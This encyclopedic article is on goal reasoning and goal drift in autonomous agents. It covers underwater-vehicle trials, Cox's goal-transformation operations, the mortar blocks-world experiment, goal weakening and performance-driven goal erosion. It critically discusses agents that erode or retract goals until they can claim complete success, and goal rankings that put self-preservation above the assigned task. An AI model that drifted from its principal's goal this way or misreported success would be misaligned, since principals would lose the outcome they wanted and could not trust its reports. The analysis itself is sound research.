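# Goal transformation and goal drift in autonomous agents

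## Why some agents are built to change their own goals

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person directing each one. It usually works towards a goal that somebody else set. Some agents can also change that goal while they run, by dropping it, postponing it, settling for less or taking up a different one. Goal reasoning is deliberation about which goals to form, pursue, change or drop. A goal transformation is a single operation that takes a goal and returns either the same goal or a different one. Goal drift happens when the goal an agent pursues moves away from the one it started with, without the approval of the person or organisation it works for. The question that connects these subjects is whether a series of goal transformations, each reasonable at the time, can leave an agent pursuing something nobody ever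 wanted.

Suppose a naval laboratory sends a small unmanned submarine to survey a patch of seabed for mines and come back. The laboratory is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent is the submarine together with the software that steers it. The goal is the condition the laboratory wants to hold at the end, with the region surveyed and the submarine back at its launch point. This is the original goal, and it remains the agent's goal until the agent changes it. The plan is the sequence of actions meant to achieve the goal: travel to the edge of the region, sweep it in parallel lines, and travel home. If a strong current forces a new route, the plan changes but the goal stays the same. If the submarine gives up on the survey and heads for safety, the goal has changed.

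### Planning with a fixed goal

AI planning, the field that studies how machines find such sequences of actions, began around 1966 with the problem of giving a wheeled robot some autonomy. Its basic form is classical planning. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) defines a classical planning problem as a tuple ⟨F, O, I, G⟩, where F is a set of basic facts, O is a set of operators (actions with preconditions and effects), I is the initial state, and G, the goal, is the set of facts that must hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of operators that starts from I, meets each operator's preconditions and ends in a state that contains all of G. In the paper's example, a person is inside a locked house without the keys and should end up outside with them. The plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave.

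This procedure takes G as an input and never changes it. If the planner runs out of applicable actions before it reaches G, it returns failure. Classical planning also assumes that only the agent's own actions change the world, and that a plan either satisfies the goal or does not. These simplifications are harmless for a house with one door, but they fail quickly at sea.

When a plan fails, an agent can replan, which means making a new plan for the same goal. Roberts, Vattam and colleagues (2014), in *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, describe a case where replanning is not enough. An underwater vehicle is measuring the saltiness of the water when it detects a surface vessel nearby. A motion planner will probably continue the measurements while avoiding a collision. It cannot evaluate whether the vehicle should contact the vessel, hide from it, or abandon the measurements and go home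 to report it, since those options require a different goal.

Most AI research left decisions about changing goals to people, according to a survey by Swaroop Vattam and colleagues in the workshop volume *Goal Reasoning* (2013). They give the example of a fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico whose crew hears of an explosion on an oil rig and stops fishing to rescue the rig's workers. The rescue is outside the boat's mission, but they consider it a far better outcome. Hardly any owner would object to that change, but some of the survey's other reasons for letting a machine form its own goals involve harder cases. For example, an agent that cannot finish a full report in time may aim for a draft instead, which the survey calls graceful degradation. Whether the draft is useful depends on why the principal wanted the report.

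### When an agent needs to choose its own goals

Aha, an AI researcher at the US Naval Research Laboratory, later described when this ability is worth having in *Goal Reasoning* (2018), an article that shares the volume's title. It depends partly on the availability of the operator, the human who commands the agent, either as its principal or on the principal's behalf. An operator who is always available can change the goal personally, so the agent doesn't need to. It also depends on what Aha calls the goal model, a function from situations to goals (S → G), which is like a table listing the goal to pursue in every situation the agent could meet. With a complete table, the agent would only have to look up its goal. Aha therefore considers goal reasoning useful when the operator is sometimes out of reach, nobody can write the whole table, and the agent meets situations that warrant a change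 of priorities.

Underwater vehicles fit this description well. They may be out of contact with their operators for weeks. Their sonar and other sensors give them limited information about their surroundings, which can include fishing nets, mines, an uneven seabed and other vessels. They are also expensive to lose. In 2010 the US Navy lost four, together worth a million dollars, during a training exercise and found them only after an intense search.

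An operator can also be present but too busy to manage an agent's goals. Aha's group built a goal-reasoning controller for simulated unmanned aircraft that fly as wingmen to a human pilot. The pilot can order a change of goal at any time but is busy flying, so the controller also changes goals on its own. In 200 simulated four-against-four battles with an agent that former fighter pilots had helped design, it won 165 and lost 5. It also beat versions of itself in which one component, such as the goal manager, had been simplified. It changed goals about five times more often when its engineers gave it a full list of events to treat as surprises, from low fuel to the appearance of a better target, than when it could detect only incoming missiles.

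### Goal-driven autonomy

In 2010, Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and Aha introduced goal-driven autonomy, a simple model of an agent that can change its own goals. A trial that Aha's group ran with a real underwater vehicle illustrates the model's four steps. The vehicle's mission was to reach a start point, survey a region and return to its launch point. On the way it would meet a simulated surface vessel. In some runs the vessel gave off only engine noise, while in others it also sent out active sonar pings, as a hostile vessel hunting for the vehicle would.

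The agent first detects a discrepancy. Its planner supplies each plan with a list of expectations, the states that should hold after each action, and the agent compares these with its sensor readings. Unexpected engine noise counts as a discrepancy. Next the agent generates an explanation, a hypothesis about the cause. It takes noise to mean that a vessel is within range, and pings to mean that the vessel is hostile. The third step is goal formulation, in which the agent may form a new goal based on the discrepancy, the explanation and the current state. Noise alone produced no new goal, but pings produced a high-priority goal of retreating to a safe point. In the last step, goal management, the agent keeps a set of pending goals and decides which one to hand to the planner. Here it ranked them by priority, so the retreat displaced the survey. Once the pinging stopped, the vehicle resumed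 its survey and completed the mission.

The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated runs and all six runs in the Chesapeake Bay. The trials show that the loop works on a small onboard computer and returns the vehicle to its original goal afterwards. But the engineers had decided beforehand that the vehicle should retreat after a ping. The trials therefore did not test the case that justifies goal reasoning, a situation that no engineer foresaw.

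An early mistake can also affect every later step. If the agent mistook a fishing boat's echo sounder for hostile sonar, it would reason soundly from that mistake, adopt the goal of retreating, and break off a survey that was in no danger.

### The goal lifecycle

Goal-driven autonomy barely covers how an agent suspends or revises a goal when it cannot carry out the plan. To fill that gap, Aha's group developed a fuller model, the goal lifecycle, which Roberts and colleagues set out in 2014. In this model, the agent formulates a goal, selects it, expands it into one or more possible plans, commits to the best of these, dispatches it for execution and finally marks the goal as finished. If something notable happens during execution, the agent evaluates whether it affects the goal. If it does, the agent can repair the plan, plan again from scratch, defer the goal, or formulate a new goal in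 its place. It can also drop a goal at any stage. Repairing or remaking a plan leaves the goal unchanged, but deferring a goal temporarily changes what the agent pursues, and dropping or replacing it may change that permanently.

The model separates the constraints that came with a goal, for instance from a human operator, from those the agent adds itself, which helps anyone who later wants to know where a restriction came from. The model also allows an agent whose actual path keeps deviating from the expected one to widen its expectations to match, which is less conspicuous than adopting a new goal. The agent then ignores any deviation within the wider range, including those that would previously have prompted a review.

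Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, measured how much an agent can gain by changing its goal. Their simulated rescue boat surveys island coasts for tsunami survivors and carries them to a base two at a time. Waves can knock passengers into the sea, so at the base the boat compares the people it believed were aboard with the people it delivered. If some are missing, it defers the survey and forms a new goal of going back to look for them. The boat keeps its goals in a stack, so the survey resumes when the search is over.

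When time was unlimited and waves covered at least a tenth of the map, this boat saved many more people than a boat without the recovery goal, though it took longer. When the experimenters ended the run after 1,000 time steps, the two boats saved almost the same share of people. The boat with the recovery goal saved slightly more only when waves covered 30 or 40 percent of the map. The value of the new goal therefore depended on the time available, and the principal should decide how long a rescue may take.

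### Language-model agents

Many of today's agents have no separate planner and no dedicated place to store a goal. A language-model agent is a large language model, a program that generates text, running in a loop with tools. It reads the text so far, calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result and continues. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in much this way. The context window is all the text the model can refer to when it generates a response, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as a kind of working memory. In recent Claude models it holds up to a million tokens, or fragments of words, but a long task can still fill it. Compaction then replaces older parts of the text with a shorter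 summary, from which the model continues. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance shows only later. The goal is part of this text too, so if the principal stated it in an early message and the summary replaces that message, the agent from then on works from the summary's wording of the goal.

### The operator's intent

An agent can change its goals and still do what its principal wants. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's mission from the goals that serve it, and on that account an agent can add or modify goals while the mission stays the same. In the case of the retreating submarine, the laboratory wanted a survey and wanted its vehicle back, and retreating and later resuming the survey served both aims. But the agent works from its recorded goals, and the principal may never have stated part of the mission.

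Aha describes agents that may consider other objectives when the operator is unreachable, so long as the operator's intent constrains them. Building that constraint is the hard part. His group tested a disaster-relief system in simulation with a team of vehicles. The system automatically generates each vehicle's controller from a logical specification, and the controller provably satisfies that specification. This formal guarantee covers how a vehicle carries out a goal, but not whether the system chose the right goal.

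*Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) describes planning research that treats the search for a new goal as an optimisation problem, weighing the candidate's distance from the original goal as well as the cost of the new plan. This should discourage large changes to the goal. However, the method measures distance from a formal statement of the original goal, which may have missed part of what the principal meant.

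Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained". He points out that nobody can predict every situation in a complex environment, and that guarantees are even harder to give when an agent learns as it goes. This leaves open how to ensure that an agent's decisions to change its goals stay consistent with what its operator intended.

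## The operations that change a goal

In the goal lifecycle, an agent can formulate a new goal to replace an old one, but the model does not specify which goal it should pick. Cox and Veloso (1998) had already proposed a way to find one in *Goal Transformations in Continuous Planning*. In continuous planning, a planner keeps working while the world changes. Planners at the time adapted to new information by refining their unfinished plans. Cox and Veloso argued that a planner often has to change its goals too, and that it can do this by moving from the current goal to a related one. They built several of these transformations into an existing planner, mainly to handle changes in the available resources.

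### A space of goals

On this view, an agent's possible goals form a space, and changing a goal means moving to another point in it. In one of Cox's later examples, a military planner aims to secure a town centre. If the fighting shifts to an adjacent location, even a correct plan for securing the centre becomes useless. Cox recommends changing the goal as little as possible to fit the new situation, for instance to securing the adjacent location.

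A goal consists of a predicate, which names a property or relation, and its arguments, the things it applies to. In the goal on(A, B), "on" is the predicate and blocks A and B are the arguments. An operation can change part of a goal by moving along a class hierarchy, in which general terms stand above specific ones ("mine" above "moored mine"). It can also move along an ordered set of values, a number line, or a hierarchy of wholes and parts, such as a region and its strips. Other operations add or remove whole goals. Cox's later work describes ten operations.

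| Operation | Effect on the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Moves the predicate up a class hierarchy | "Cement A onto B" becomes "put A on B" |
| Specialization | Moves the predicate down a class hierarchy | "Put A on B" becomes "cement A onto B" |
| Abstraction | Moves an argument up a class hierarchy | "Find a moored mine" becomes "find a mine" |
| Concretion | Moves an argument down a class hierarchy | "Find a mine" becomes "find a moored mine" |
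| Escalation | Moves a value up an ordered scale | "Survey 80% of the region" becomes "survey 100%" |
| Erosion | Moves a value down an ordered scale | "Survey 100% of the region" becomes "survey 80%" |
| Insertion | Adds a goal | The submarine takes on the goal of retreating to a safe point |
| Retraction | Deletes a goal from the set the agent must achieve | The submarine drops the northern strip and keeps the others |
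| Substitution | Replaces a goal with an equivalent one | "Leave neither strip unsurveyed" becomes "survey both strips" |
| Identity | Leaves the goal as it is | The submarine keeps its survey goal after a false alarm |

Generalization and abstraction differ only in whether the predicate or an argument becomes more general, so "generalization" can serve as the name for both.

Some of these operations are part of ordinary planning. In the locked house example, a planner performs an insertion when it adopts "have the keys" as a subgoal. Goal-driven autonomy mostly uses insertion and retraction.

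The operations also differ in how much they can change a goal. Generalization moves a goal only to the class directly above its present one, and erosion moves it only down a scale, so anyone who knows which operation the agent used also knows roughly how the new goal relates to the old one. By contrast, a retraction followed by an insertion can replace any goal with any other. Cox and his later co-workers urge caution with all goal changes, and give the example of an agent that retracts its goals until it has none left.

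### The formal model

Cox and his co-workers later gave the idea a formal definition. Their model adds to classical planning a function, β (beta), that can change the goal:

β : S × G → G

Here S is the set of possible world states and G is the set of possible goals. The function takes the current state s and goal g and returns a goal g′, which may be the same as g.

To get from g to g′, the agent draws on a set of transformations. Each transformation, written δ (delta), has four parts:

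δ = (head, parameter, preconditions, result)

The head of an operation is its name, such as "generalization", and the parameter is the goal the operation applies to. The preconditions must all hold before the agent may use the operation. The result is the new goal. Planners describe actions in much the same format.

An agent can apply several transformations in one decision. A procedure named "choose" goes through the available transformations and keeps every one whose preconditions hold. If it keeps δ₁, δ₂ and so on up to δₙ, the new goal is

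g′ = δₙ(… δ₂(δ₁(g)))

Suppose a submarine must identify every object on the seabed across 100% of a region, but its battery is running down. Erosion reduces the required coverage to 80% of the region. Generalization then replaces identifying objects with detecting them, which is a less specific achievement. The planner receives only the final goal of detecting every object across 80% of the region.

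The procedure tests all the preconditions before the agent applies any operations. In the example, the generalization would pass because the battery was too low to identify everything in the whole region. The procedure would not check whether the battery was still too low after the erosion had cut the work by a fifth. The submarine might therefore give up identifying objects when it only needed to give up part of the region.

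The agent keeps its goals in a list, the goal agenda. When β changes a goal, the new version replaces the old one in the list. Three decisions in a row look like this:

g₁ = β(s₀, g₀)
g₂ = β(s₁, g₁)
g₃ = β(s₂, g₂)

The original goal, g₀, appears only in the first line. The third decision depends on g₂ and the state of the world at that moment. If two submarines in the same situation reach the same g₂ from different original goals, the function gives them the same g₃. Cox's advice to alter a goal as little as possible does not change this, because it concerns the distance from the current goal. The definition does not measure how far the agent has moved in total.

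A designer could add a precondition that compares the proposed goal with the original one. This would fit naturally into the model, because an agent can change its goals either inside the planner or at a metacognitive level, where it inspects a trace of its own reasoning. Cox and his co-workers wrote out two goal-changing operations in full, generalization and specialization, but neither includes such a comparison.

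### Generalization step by step

The goal stable-on(A, B) means that block A rests on block B with mortar between them. Three preconditions must hold before the agent can generalize this goal.

First, the predicate "stable-on" must belong to the agent's class hierarchy, and A and B must be objects the agent knows about. This ensures the goal is well formed.

Second, the predicate must have a parent in the hierarchy. The parent of "stable-on" is "on", which covers every way of resting one block on another, with or without mortar. The parent must not be ⊤, a placeholder above the root of the hierarchy (its most general class) that does not name a usable predicate. The agent therefore cannot generalize a goal that has already reached the root.

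Third, the agent must lack the resources for the current goal. Only this precondition concerns the agent's situation. If all three hold, the goal becomes on(A, B), which has the same blocks but the more general predicate.

The guard stops the agent from generalizing past the root, but the agent can still reach the root. Suppose the hierarchy ran from "stable-on" to "on", then to "near", and finally to a root class "related-to". If the agent kept running short of resources, three generalizations would leave it with the goal that A be related to B, which would probably be true before the agent moved any blocks.

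The designer of the hierarchy also decides, perhaps unintentionally, which substitute goals the agent will accept. If "stable-on" had "touching" as its parent, the same operation would let the agent lay the two blocks side by side on the table. The hierarchy records that one class is more general than another, but not why the principal wanted the specific one.

Specialization reverses generalization when the agent has resources to spare. It requires a more specific class, which need not be the one the goal came from. If "on" had two children, "stable-on" and "balanced-on", an agent could generalize a goal from "stable-on" to "on" and later specialize it to "balanced-on". Both moves would satisfy their preconditions, but the agent would end up balancing blocks that it was supposed to cement.

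### The mortar experiment

Cox's group built goal transformation into MIDCA, the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture, a software framework for agents. They tested it in a version of the blocks world, a standard planning problem in which an agent stacks blocks into towers. The agent always started with goals that required sturdy towers with mortar in every joint, but the supply of mortar was limited. When it ran short, the agent could generalize some of its goals from "stable-on" to "on" and stack those blocks without mortar.

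The group varied the amount of mortar and the number of goals across 260 runs. They compared an agent that could change its goals with one that could not, and scored each as a percentage of what it would have earned if every tower had used mortar throughout. The two agents did equally well when there was enough mortar, but when mortar was scarce relative to the number of goals, the agent that changed its goals scored higher and the other's score fell as low as zero.

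The scoring rule gives one point for each block in a tower and one more for each joint with mortar. A tower of four blocks has three joints, so a fully mortared one earns 4 + 3 = 7 points. If the agent has only one piece of mortar, it can generalize its goals for two of the three joints and build a tower worth 4 + 1 = 5 points, or 71% of the maximum. An agent with fixed goals finds no plan for mortaring all three joints, so it builds nothing and earns 0.

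A tower of n blocks earns n points without mortar and at most 2n − 1 points with it, while building no tower earns zero. The scoring rule therefore guaranteed that a dry tower would be worth more than half as much as a sturdy one. The runs showed that the software could detect the shortage, change the right goals and plan for the new ones, but the scoring rule had already ensured that the changes would be worth making.

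The group could call the result an improvement because the experimenters fixed the score before the runs, the agent could not alter it, and it gave partial credit. Success at the current goal would have been a worse measure, because an agent that changes its goal to one mortared joint and two dry ones can achieve that goal completely with a tower that has one mortared joint. Cox and Veloso reported that their planner could completely solve the transformed problem, but this does not show how much of the original problem it solved.

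A different principal might score the same tower differently. If the tower has to carry a load that only three mortared joints can support, the weaker tower is worthless, or harmful if somebody trusts it with the load. The agent's preconditions would still be the same, so it would make the same change. Even a principal who is happy with one mortared joint may care which one it is. In the group's worked example, the agent used its only piece of mortar between the top two blocks and left the lower joints dry, but the score would have been 5 points wherever the mortar went.

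Many principals never supply a score. A laboratory that sends a submarine to survey a region may not have worked out what 80% of the survey is worth. The agent can tell that the new goal is achievable and close to the old one in the hierarchy, but it cannot infer from this whether the laboratory would prefer 80% of a survey today or a full survey next week. Somebody has to state that preference, either in advance or when the agent asks.

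### Choosing among operations

The mortar experiment left open how an agent should decide between changing its plan and changing its goal, which the group described as a hard decision. *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2021) made some progress on this question by studying the choice between two goal operations, selecting the next goal from the agenda and formulating a new one. In the study, a simulated underwater vehicle searched a marine sanctuary off the coast of Georgia for places where tagged fish gather. Sometimes a remora, a fish that clings to larger animals, attached itself to the vehicle and halved its speed. If the vehicle ignored it, another could halve the speed again. Interrupting the survey to deal with the first remora could therefore save time overall.

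*Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox, 2022) added goal change to the options. When something unexpected happens, the agent first estimates how badly the event affects its goals and its health (a number that starts at 100) and how often the event is likely to recur. It converts each estimate into "high" or "low" using thresholds set by a human expert. It then classifies its goals by importance, and finally estimates whether it has enough resources. It assumes it does if it expects to achieve more than 85% of its goals, which means at least 22 if it has 25 areas to survey.

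The agent then applies a list of rules in order. If any of the effects is high and resources are sufficient, it formulates a new goal to deal with the problem. When a remora attacks, for example, the vehicle takes on the goal of gliding backwards to shake it off. If all the effects are low and resources are sufficient, the agent chooses between selecting another goal and changing the current one. It prefers the operation that produces the more important type of goal or, if the types are the same, the one that uses fewer resources.

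Both of these preferences can work against the principal. The ranking puts crisis goals first, then goals of preserving the agent or its resources, and then achievement goals, which are the tasks the agent was sent to do. That order makes sense for an expensive vehicle, but in a rescue a principal might accept losing the vehicle. The preference for operations that use fewer resources also tends to favour weaker goals, since a less demanding goal usually needs less.

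The researchers tested the procedure in the marine survey and in a construction task, where the agent built towers while an arsonist set fire to them and a thief stole blocks. They ran 300 survey trials and 2,000 construction trials for each type of agent. An agent that ignored every unexpected event achieved the fewest goals. An agent that chose among the relevant operations at random did better, but eventually ran out of resources. The agent that followed the rules gradually caught up with an agent working in a world where nothing went wrong.

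These scores counted only the main goals of each task, not goals the agents formulated along the way. An agent could not raise its score by inventing easy goals and achieving them, so the result is good evidence that some departures from a task help to complete it. It is weaker evidence that changing goals in particular helps, because the comparison tested the whole set of rules at once and did not separate the effect of changing goals from the effects of selecting and formulating them.

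Kondrakunta and colleagues also suggest a rule that an agent without enough resources should delegate its goals to another agent. This preserves the principal's goal if the other agent receives it. In a second simulation by Rizzo and colleagues, two aircraft surveyed 15 areas under deadlines, and wind could delay the slower one. An aircraft that could not finish an area in time dropped the goal and reported this to a central controller, which could reassign it to the other aircraft. The further an aircraft was from base, the more likely its message was to fail. As the researchers made communication less reliable, the controller reassigned fewer goals and the aircraft surveyed less ground.

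## Making a goal weaker or wider

If no other agent can take over a goal that has become too hard, the agent may have to adopt a weaker one. In logic, one goal entails another if every outcome that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The second goal is weaker if it does not also entail the first. For example, "survey 100% of the region" entails "survey at least 80% of the region", but a submarine that has surveyed 85% satisfies only the weaker goal.

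*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe and colleagues, 2024) applies the same definition to machines that must relax their requirements in bad conditions. The definition depends only on which outcomes satisfy each goal, not on how similar the two goals look when written down.

### Counting the outcomes

A tower of four blocks has three joints, each with or without mortar, so there are eight possible towers. Only one meets the original goal of mortar in every joint. Each time the agent generalizes the goal to make mortar optional in one more joint, the number of acceptable towers doubles. The agent in the mortar experiment did this for two joints, so four of the eight towers qualified. If it had done so for all three, all eight would have qualified.

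Erosion can also reduce the requirement from three mortared joints to one, but the resulting goal differs from the one produced by relaxing two named joints. "Mortar at least one joint" accepts seven of the eight possible towers, all but the completely dry one. Relaxing two named joints accepts only four, because the remaining joint must have mortar. An agent can meet either goal by mortaring one joint, but a principal who cares about the bottom joint is safe only if the agent keeps the requirement for that joint.

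If the original goal entails a second goal and the second entails a third, the original also entails the third. An agent that has only ever weakened its goal will therefore still accept any outcome the principal first asked for, but it no longer has a reason to prefer that outcome. Suppose more mortar arrives after the agent has relaxed two joints. The fully mortared tower would satisfy its goal, but so would the tower with one mortared joint, which takes less work to build. A planner that minimises work will build the tower with one mortared joint.

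### Giving up more than necessary

An agent can often restore a workable goal in several ways, and the first one it finds may give up too much of the original goal. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) illustrates this with an arbiter, a controller that gives two devices access to a shared communication channel. The arbiter must eventually answer every request, must never admit both devices at once, and must admit neither while it is inactive. Its designers assumed that it would always be active, but this assumption fails when somebody switches it off.

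An earlier repair method dropped the assumption altogether. The arbiter might then stay inactive forever, and it could not both answer requests and refuse access while inactive, so the method also dropped the rule about inactivity. Georgescu and colleagues point out that a smaller change would have been enough. If the arbiter assumes only that it will always become active again at some point, it can wait until then and keep all its rules. In their five case studies, their method found repairs that preserved every original guarantee.

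Weakening an assumption more than necessary can also cause problems later. Suppose a system can relax its assumptions in two ways, A or B, and neither is weaker than the other. It chooses A, and then something happens that B would have allowed but A does not. A procedure that only weakens assumptions cannot switch to B, so it has to adopt an assumption weaker than both. Under that assumption, the system may have to weaken its guarantees too, which it could have avoided by choosing B at the start. Georgescu and colleagues therefore recommend weakening assumptions gradually, because small changes leave more options open.

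### Generalizing and then specializing

An agent that generalizes a goal and then specializes it can end up with a goal that is neither weaker nor stronger than the original. The agent that went from cementing blocks to balancing them did this. An agent can also change the objects in a goal this way. For example, a submarine has the goal of finding a moored mine, which floats on a cable above the seabed. When its battery runs low, it generalizes the goal to finding any mine. Later it finds that it has power to spare and specializes the goal to finding a buried mine.

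Each step follows the rules, but finding a buried mine does not satisfy the original goal of finding a moored one, or vice versa. The second step does more damage than the first. When the goal was to find any mine, a moored one still counted, but now the submarine can pass a moored mine and keep searching. If the class "mine" has four subclasses and the agent chooses among them without consulting the original goal, only one of the four choices restores that goal.

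Specialization on its own is safer. An agent that changes "find a moored mine" to "find a moored mine with a contact fuse" has made its task harder, and it may fail or use up resources that its other goals need. But if it succeeds, it will also have achieved the principal's original goal, however many times it has specialized.

The order of the operations therefore matters. If every class has a single parent, an agent that specializes once and then generalizes once returns to its original goal. An agent that generalizes first returns only if it picks the right subclass when it specializes. It could make sure of this by checking that the specialized goal entails the original one, but only if it had kept a copy of the original.

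### "Every" and "some"

Replacing a class with a wider one can make a goal weaker or stronger, depending on the quantifier, the word that indicates how many members of the class the goal concerns. "Find a moored mine" means finding at least one, so widening the class weakens the goal by giving the submarine more ways to succeed. If the submarine has to identify every moored mine, widening the class strengthens the goal because there are more mines to identify.

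| Original goal | Goal with the wider class | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identify at least one moored mine | Identify at least one mine | Weaker |
| Identify every moored mine | Identify every mine | Stronger |
| Touch no moored mine | Touch no mine | Stronger |
| Identify exactly five moored mines | Identify exactly five mines | Neither |

In the last row, a submarine that identifies five moored mines and two buried ones meets the original goal but not the new one. If it identifies three moored mines and two buried ones, it meets only the new goal.

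An agent that overlooks the quantifier when it generalizes a goal could make its resource shortage worse. Suppose a submarine lacks the power to identify every moored mine and has a rule to generalize its goal whenever it lacks resources. It widens the class to "every mine", which requires even more power, so the rule applies again and the goal becomes "identify every underwater object". The submarine will keep generalizing until it reaches the top of its class hierarchy. This problem could not arise in the mortar experiment because the goals there named particular blocks.

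When a goal covers every member of a class, the agent has to narrow the class to make its task easier. Changing "identify every mine" to "identify every moored mine" is a specialization, but it weakens the goal. This is an exception to the rule that specialization preserves the original goal, and a safety check that automatically approved every specialization would miss it. If the agent keeps narrowing the class, it may eventually reach one with no members in the region, which would satisfy the goal without the agent identifying anything.

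Replacing a goal's predicate with a more general one can make the goal weaker or stronger. "Detect every mine" is weaker than "identify every mine", because a submarine that has identified a mine must also have detected it. But a more general predicate makes a prohibition stronger, so "disturb no mine" rules out more than "detonate no mine". To know whether a more general predicate will weaken a goal, the agent needs to examine the whole goal, including its quantifiers and negations. An instruction in ordinary English may leave these out. "Check the mines in the northern strip" probably means all of them, but a principal who wants a quick sample might use the same words.

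### An empty set of goals

Removing a requirement cannot rule out any outcome, so retraction never makes a set of goals stronger. An agent that keeps retracting goals eventually reaches the empty set, which Cox and his co-workers warned was unsatisfactory. An empty set doesn't require any facts to be true, so the initial state already satisfies it, and the agent can report complete success with a plan that contains no actions.

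Georgescu and colleagues' definition of a repair has the same limit. Replacing all of a system's assumptions and guarantees with "true", a statement that always holds, meets its formal conditions. Since this discards everything the system was supposed to do, the researchers rank repairs by how much of the original specification each one preserves.

The ranking cannot settle every case. In one of their examples, the controller of a mine pump must switch the pump on when the water is high and keep it off when there is methane, because the gas could explode. The designers assumed that high water and methane would never occur together. When they do, the controller must give up one of the rules. Neither rule entails the other, so logic provides no reason to prefer either, though someone who knows the danger of methane would keep the second. Georgescu and colleagues conclude that the procedure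 should keep both options and let a person who understands the mine choose.

### Goals that follow performance

In a newspaper column, the systems scientist Meadows (1991) described how people erode their own goals, a pattern she called "drift to low performance". Her jogging goal fell from six miles to four, then two, then none. She saw the same thing in the US federal budget, where a deficit of $100 billion had once seemed shameful, but by then one of more than $300 billion attracted little comment. People act when they notice a gap between their goal and their present state. If they close the gap by lowering the goal, they lose the reason to act, and performance can fall further.

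A small model with invented numbers illustrates the process. Let G be the goal and P the performance, both starting at 100. In each period the goal moves down by 10% of the gap between them. Effort closes 30% of the same gap, but wear and tear costs 4 points of performance:

G′ = G − 0.1(G − P)
P′ = P + 0.3(G − P) − 4

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the new gap, which is 0.6 times the old gap plus 4. The gap therefore grows from 0 to 4, then to 6.4 and 7.84, and settles at 10, since 0.6 × 10 + 4 = 10. From then on, the equations make the goal fall by a tenth of the gap, or 1 point, every period indefinitely.

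| Period | Eroding goal | Performance with eroding goal | Performance with goal fixed at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 87.0 |
| 25 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 86.7 |
| 50 | 52.5 | 42.5 | 86.7 |

With a fixed goal, performance stops falling when effort, which recovers 30% of the gap, offsets the 4-point loss, so it settles about 13.3 points below the goal. The agent with the eroding goal ends up only 10 points below its goal, but it has lost more than half its performance. Anyone who judged the two agents only by how close they came to their current goals would prefer that agent.

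The endless decline depends on the constant loss. Without that loss, a single setback has only a limited effect. If performance dropped to 60 while the goal was 100, they would move towards each other and meet at 90. The goal would stay 10 points lower but fall no further.

Barlas and Yasarcan, in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, built a fuller simulation of how this happens among people. In their model, managers start an improvement programme with a stated goal, such as a certain level of customer satisfaction. The participants work towards an implicit goal of their own, which may differ from it. This implicit goal depends partly on the stated goal and partly on traditional performance, an average of what they have achieved in the past. A weight w between 0 and 1 determines how much the stated goal counts:

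implicit goal = w × stated goal + (1 − w) × traditional performance

The implicit goal approaches this value after a delay. When w is 0, the participants ignore the stated goal, and the implicit goal erodes towards past performance. It can temporarily fall below their current performance. When w is 0.5, the implicit goal drops at first but then recovers to the stated goal. It recovers because performance, traditional performance and the implicit goal are all equal once everything has settled, and the equation shows that if w is above 0, they can be equal only at the stated goal.

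### Floors

The simplest protection against erosion is a floor, a level below which the agent may not lower its goal. In the small model, a floor of 80 would take effect after 23 periods, and performance would settle at about 66.7. Until the floor takes effect, the goal falls as fast as it would without one. A principal should therefore expect performance at the floor or somewhat below it, and should choose a level that would be acceptable as the usual result.

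Someone also has to choose the floor in advance and decide what the agent should do when it cannot meet that floor. A floor that is too high may lead the agent to abandon work that still has value, while one that is too low offers little protection.

The effect of a minimum goal also depends on what it is measured from. Barlas and Yasarcan include a minimum acceptable goal in one of their policies, but they set it at most 45 points above current performance. If performance fell from 300 to 200, this minimum could fall from 345 to 245. Managers would always ask for some improvement, but unlike a fixed floor, this minimum cannot prevent a long decline.

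### A weight on the original goal

Meadows proposed a stricter remedy: "Hold goals absolute." In the weighted equation, this means setting w to 1. A smaller weight would let the goal respond to performance while still pulling it back towards the original.

In the small model, the goal could move 10% of the way each period towards a weighted average of its original value and current performance. If the original value has a weight of one half, the goal settles at about 86.7 and performance at 73.3. If it has a weight of one quarter, they settle at 60 and about 46.7. Weighting the original value stops the endless decline here, but it does not restore the original goal. It does in Barlas and Yasarcan's model, because their participants estimate how much performance they are losing and make a separate effort to replace it.

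Keeping the original goal hurts performance when the goal is unreachable. The agent with fixed goals in the mortar experiment earned nothing when it ran short of mortar. Barlas and Yasarcan found a human version of the same problem when they added a deadline of 200 days and let the participants lose motivation. Performance started at 100, and a stated goal of 400 led to success. With a goal of 450, performance recovered for a time, but the participants gave up as the deadline approached. With a goal of 600, they never really recovered from the first disappointment.

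The managers in the model did better when they adjusted the stated goal themselves. They set it at 900, lowered it until performance started to improve, and then raised it again. Performance reached about 500 within 200 days and, given 500 days, reached the ideal level of 1,000. Temporarily lowering a goal can thus work better than holding it fixed. In this model, the benefit comes largely from restoring people's motivation, which a planning program doesn't have. The feedback loop could still occur in software if an agent uses its past results to estimate what it can achieve.

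Meadows wrote mainly about public standards that people could have met with more effort, so keeping those standards fixed made sense. The builder without mortar will fail if the goal stays fixed, because no effort can overcome the shortage. An agent that knows only that its performance is low cannot tell whether more effort would help.

### Restoring the goal

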